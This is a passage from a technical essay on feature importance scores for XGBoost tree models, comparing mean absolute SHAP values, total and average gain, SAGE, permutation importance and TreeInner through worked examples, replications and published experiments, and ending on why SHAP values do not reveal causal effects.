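The SHAP values of a single prediction add up as the accuracy requirement demands in both versions of Tree SHAP, but the bars in a chart of mean |SHAP| do not add up to any natural total. In Model A they add up to 40, which matches neither the 1,200 points of squared error the model removes nor the average distance of 30 between its predictions and their mean. As a description of the whole model, the score Lundberg recommended therefore fails the accuracy requirement, while total gain meets it by adding up to the error removed.

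Mean |SHAP| is still useful, because it is in the same units as the model's output and calculating it doesn't require the true outcomes. But someone who wants to know how much each feature contributes to the model's performance needs a different score.

The 2017 workshop paper had left this problem for later, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, took it up with a method called SAGE. SAGE applies the Shapley rule to predictive power, defined for a set of features *S* as

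$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, *Y* is the true outcome, *f*∅ is the model's average prediction, and *f*ₛ is its expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. For the original Fever and Cough models, this gives each symptom 600 in Model A, and gives Fever 600 and Cough 825 in Model B. Averaging gain over both orders gives the same shares.

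Covert, Lundberg and colleagues describe mean |SHAP| as a heuristic measure of global importance. They prove that a SAGE value is the average of a feature's SHAP values when SHAP explains the loss for each case instead of the prediction. The SHAP package can explain the log loss of tree models this way, but only with the interventional version. SAGE estimates the average directly by sampling, and needed between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth as many model evaluations as calculating SHAP values for each case and averaging them.

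To test SAGE, the researchers chose several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets and trained a new model on each subset. They measured the correlation between the total importance of the features in a subset and the new model's performance. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets, but its lead over the next best method was tiny. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, for example, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance. The comparison did not include gain or mean |SHAP|, the scores in Lundberg's post, so it does not show that SAGE would improve on either.

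SAGE also has the difficulty with unknown features. If the model uses only Fever and the ten patients' symptoms are correlated, SAGE as defined gives Cough 288 of the 1,600 points of error that the model removes. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports Verdinelli and Wasserman's criticism that such credit makes Shapley values unsuitable for selecting features. A feature gets zero only if it is independent of both the outcome and every other feature. Covert and colleagues had noted that SAGE can credit unused features, and considered this desirable in some cases. Their sampling method, however, draws values for the unknown features without regard to the known ones, so it would give Cough nothing here. It also produces unrealistic cases, which they consider a defect.

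### When gain divides the error fairly

Total gain is distorted because each tree splits on the features in only one order, so averaging over trees with different orders can correct it. For Model A, a Fever-first tree gives Fever 400 and Cough 800, and a Cough-first tree gives the reverse. If half the trees are of each kind, both features average 600, which matches their Shapley shares of the error.

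Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge a general version of this defense. They state that gain becomes consistent for an infinite collection of fully grown trees that choose their splits at random. They base this on earlier work connecting gain with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They also prove that the Saabas method's credits approach SHAP values under the same conditions if all features are yes-or-no.

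XGBoost builds a limited number of trees, usually of limited depth, and picks their splits greedily. Adding trees alone does not make up for this. If XGBoost learned Model B from the original, evenly spread patients with a low learning rate and no penalties, each tree would leave the next one the same pattern of errors, slightly reduced. Cough would therefore be the better first split in every tree, and total gain would still rank Fever above Cough.

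## What practitioners did with the argument

Data scientists could start using SHAP without reading Lundberg's post. XGBoost already computed SHAP values when the post appeared, and Lundberg's papers and notebooks made much the same case for them. The growing use of SHAP is therefore poor evidence of the post's influence, which can be traced only where people mention the post.

Williams, for example, found the post while trying to understand a churn model, and took from it the idea that consistency and accuracy can help people choose among feature importance scores.

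In 2019, the actuary Andrew Ngai adopted the two requirements in the Actuaries Institute's *Feature Importance and the SHAP approach to machine learning models* and recommended the post as a less technical explanation than the papers. To test the argument, he trained an XGBoost model on house prices and ranked its features by average gain, total gain, split count, permutation importance and SHAP. The order differed even among the top three features.

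Ngai then compared the rankings with plots of how the model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. Average gain ranked the quality of a house's exterior second, but the plot showed that it made little difference to the prediction. Average gain scored living area too low because the trees split on it many times, often for a small improvement. Ngai also preferred SHAP to total gain, because living area, which SHAP ranked first, moved the predictions over a slightly wider range than overall quality did. This second comparison is weaker because the plots and SHAP both measure how far a feature moves predictions, while gain measures how much error it removes. The plots are therefore likely to agree with SHAP more than with gain.

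### Liu's replication

Yang Liu, who wrote an R package for drawing SHAP plots, ran Lundberg's Fever and Cough example in XGBoost. Liu's guide, *The SHAPforxgboost package* (2019), takes the example from one of Lundberg's papers, so it responds to the argument but not to the post.

Liu trained a single tree on the four cases of Model A twice, changing only the order of the columns. With Fever in the first column, Cough got 67 percent of the total gain and Fever 33 percent. With Cough first, the shares were reversed. Cover also flipped, and was higher for the first column both times. Mean |SHAP| was 20 for both features in both runs. The two symptoms are equally good first splits, so XGBoost had apparently broken the tie by column order.

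Each feature also accounted for half of the splits, which means XGBoost had left out the useless split in Lundberg's drawing. Average gain fails on Lundberg's example only when the trees are pruned this way, so the replication supports his case against the "gain" that Python users see.

SHAP passes Liu's test partly because the symptoms are independent. For the ten patients whose symptoms tend to occur together, XGBoost's path-dependent SHAP gives a mean |SHAP| of 26 to whichever symptom the tree splits on first and 16.4 to the other. Swapping the columns would therefore swap these scores too.

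Others repeated only the first step of Lundberg's argument. *Model explainability*, an online guide, tells readers never to trust the importance scores of tree models because the scores contradict one another, and recommends Shapley values. Its example, three conflicting XGBoost rankings, is similar to the one in Lundberg's post, but the SHAP notebook also has one like it, so the guide's source is unclear.

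### The case for permutation importance

Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018) had recommended a different remedy, permutation importance, in *Beware Default Random Forest Importances* a few weeks before Lundberg's post came out. Their co-author Jeremy Howard teaches the fast.ai machine learning courses. They were writing about random forests, which train many trees separately and average their predictions. The usual importance score for a random forest adds up the improvement from each feature's splits, much as total gain does.

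To test that score, they added a column of random numbers to data on New York apartment listings and trained a random forest to predict how much interest each listing would attract. The score ranked the random numbers above the number of bedrooms, while permutation importance ranked them last. The score overrated the random numbers because a column with thousands of different values offers thousands of places to split, and some of those splits will fit the training data by luck.

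Lundberg had found a different fault in total gain, which gives the wrong importance to the two-valued features Fever and Cough because of their order in the tree. The random column scores well because the model has fitted noise. A consistent measure can still score that column highly, since the model does rely on it.

Parr and colleagues also saw no need for accuracy, and wrote that only the relative strengths of the features matter. Their other reasons were practical. The method works with any model and does not require retraining. On one dataset with 452,122 training records and 36 features, it took about four seconds using 3,500 cases that the model had not trained on.

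Correlated features are the main weakness of permutation importance. When Parr and colleagues duplicated the longitude column in the apartment data and retrained the forest, each copy got about half the importance. In a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features, a forest classified about 95 percent of cases correctly, yet no feature looked important. Many of the features, such as mean radius, mean perimeter and mean area, carry nearly the same information, so shuffling any one of them barely lowers the forest's accuracy. Parr and colleagues suggest shuffling such features together as a group.

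They also cite research by Strobl and others which found that permutation importance overestimates the importance of correlated features. It can also underestimate it. Two copies of a useful feature each look less important than the information they share, while a feature that has no effect of its own can look important because the model uses it as a substitute for one that does.

### What XGBoost kept

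XGBoost's developers kept the scores that Lundberg had criticized and, later in 2018, added total gain and total cover to the Python package in version 0.80. The release notes list the change in one line and give no reason, so there is no evidence that the post prompted it. The addition would have been an odd response to Lundberg, because he and Lee had shown that total gain is inconsistent.

According to the XGBoost documentation, the get_score function still counts splits by default in version 3.1.0, released in September 2025. But MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python* notes that the package's second interface, modeled on the scikit-learn library, defaults to average gain. Two people could therefore train the same model, keep the default settings, and report different feature rankings.

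ELI5, another library for explaining models, also defaults to average gain for XGBoost. For single predictions, it uses an approach based on the Saabas method, which Lundberg had shown to be inconsistent. XGBoost has continued to develop its SHAP support. According to the project's announcement, version 3.3.0, from June 2026, extends it for trees that predict several outcomes at once.

Tutorials are similarly divided. Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Interpret Your XGBoost Model* teaches the built-in importance plot, while Mukherjee's *From Code to Clarity*, updated in May 2025, teaches XGBoost together with SHAP. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, from the SciPy conference proceedings, applies SHAP to an XGBoost model of the census data Lundberg used and calls its attributions "consistent and theoretically grounded". That description is true of XGBoost's own path-dependent values only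 in a narrow sense.

The online course *Decision making with ML in accounting* trains XGBoost to predict companies' market valuations from 23 features and uses SHAP to explain the model. However, it advises students to rank the features with SAGE, on the grounds that SHAP is prone to errors with the least important ones.

### Gain and SHAP in experiments

Researchers can check that claim by generating data in which they know which features matter. *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021) used six features, three of them unrelated to the outcome. The other three had true importances of 80, 10 and 10 percent, measured by the error they remove. Averaged over 2,000 repetitions with 5,000 cases, XGBoost's own score gave the three irrelevant features a combined 3 percent, and SHAP gave them 20 percent. In noisier data, the figures were 10 and 32 percent.

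Most of this gap, which seems to count against SHAP, comes from the units. Gain is measured in squared error, so a feature that moves predictions a tenth as far as another gets roughly a hundredth of the credit, while mean |SHAP| gives it a tenth. Taking the square roots of XGBoost's scores and rescaling them to total 100 percent gives the irrelevant features 18 percent in the first dataset and 29 percent in the noisier one, close to SHAP's figures. On average, both scores ranked every relevant feature above every irrelevant one.

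The units still matter to anyone who drops features below a fixed cutoff. In the less noisy data, a 5 percent cutoff would keep all six features with SHAP. With XGBoost's score, it would keep only one, and two of the five discarded features matter.

*On the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensemble Explainability Methods* (Yasodhara, Asgarian and colleagues, 2021) compared gain and SHAP more directly. For each run, the researchers generated 300 cases, gave each feature a random weight between −10 and 10, and set the outcome according to whether the weighted sum was above the median. They then checked whether each score ranked the features by the size of their weights. Over 50 runs with five features, gain identified the top feature 44 percent of the time and SHAP 50 percent. For the second and third features, gain was ahead by 2 points. After they added a little noise to the features, SHAP was ahead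 on all three, by 2, 12 and 14 points.

Both scores did badly, although the models predicted well. The answer key may be partly at fault. About half of the features were yes-or-no, with the proportion of yeses chosen at random. A feature that is "yes" for 1 person in 100 hardly affects the outcomes, however large its weight, so a good importance score should rank it low. It is also unclear which version of gain they tested. They describe an average over trees, which would rank features as total gain does, but XGBoost's scikit-learn interface averages over splits.

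Their results on stability do not depend on the answer key. They retrained models with different settings and measured how well the old and new rankings agreed, on a scale where 100 percent is perfect agreement. For XGBoost models of forest fires in Portugal, agreement averaged about 60 percent for gain and 90 percent for SHAP. SHAP's advantage was smaller on other datasets and mostly disappeared for other kinds of tree model. In a side experiment with ten interchangeable features, XGBoost gave all the importance to whichever came first in the data, so the column-order effect Liu found also occurs outside toy examples. SHAP could not correct this, because features the trees never use get a SHAP value of zero.

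Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, looked for a way to avoid crediting features for noise. Sun proved that a feature's total gain equals the sum, over all trees and training cases, of the credit the feature receives multiplied by the error that earlier trees left in that case. The credits come from a version of the Saabas method adjusted for XGBoost's penalty λ. Sun's method, TreeInner, applies the same formula to held-out cases, using either these credits or SHAP values. When a tree has fitted only noise, its corrections are as likely to be wrong as right on new cases, so the credit tends to cancel out or turn negative.

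Sun tested this on artificial data with 50 features, 5 of them relevant, and on 80 measurements from the fruit fly genome, with outcomes simulated from 5 of them. Sun made the artificial data hard by choosing the relevant features from among those with the fewest distinct values. The table gives the chance that a relevant feature outranks an irrelevant one, averaged over 20 runs, where guessing would score 0.5.

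| Score | Artificial, yes-or-no outcome | Artificial, numerical outcome | Genome, yes-or-no outcome | Genome, numerical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Permutation importance, held-out cases | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| TreeInner with Saabas-type credits | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| TreeInner with SHAP values | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

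SHAP did better than total gain in every column, though on the genome data the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On the artificial data with a numerical outcome, both scores usually ranked irrelevant features above relevant ones. Applying gain's formula to held-out cases helped more there than switching to SHAP. Calculating mean |SHAP| on held-out cases made almost no difference, because the score doesn't depend on how well predictions match outcomes. Parr and colleagues' complaint about the default scores therefore also applies to SHAP, at least for someone who wants to know which features matter in the data and not just in the model.

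### SHAP values and causes

Even a model that has fitted no noise can mislead someone who wants to change an outcome. Lundberg himself made this point in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article he wrote with four Microsoft colleagues, including Dillon and LaRiviere. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained XGBoost to predict who would renew. Because they had written the simulation, they knew the true effect of every feature.

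By mean |SHAP|, the three most important features were the customer's discount, advertising spending on the customer and the number of bugs the customer reported. According to the SHAP values, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts were less likely to. A manager who took these relationships as causal would conclude that smaller discounts and more bugs would increase renewals.

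In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one slightly reduces it. Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs, and tend to renew. Discounts slightly increase renewal, but the sales staff give the largest ones to customers who seem least interested. The model has no data on how much a customer needs the product, so it uses bug reports and discounts as proxies for that need.

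SHAP describes this model correctly. Consistency and accuracy both concern how a feature's credit relates to the model, and the model does predict renewal more often for people who report bugs. Dillon and colleagues note that this prediction is useful for forecasting revenue, because the forecast only has to be right about customers who keep behaving as they did before.

In the simulation, advertising has no effect on renewal. The model's error about it is harder to notice, because advertising could plausibly persuade people to renew. The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily or have recently upgraded, so XGBoost can efficiently use ad spending as a single feature that summarizes both. In this case the company has the data to correct the mistake. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which predicts both advertising and renewal from the other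 features and then tests whether the unexplained parts of the two are related. They found no evidence that advertising had an effect.

The same method fails for discounts. It still estimates a large negative effect, because it cannot adjust for a need that nobody measured. To learn what discounts do, the company would have to give them to customers chosen at random and see who renews.
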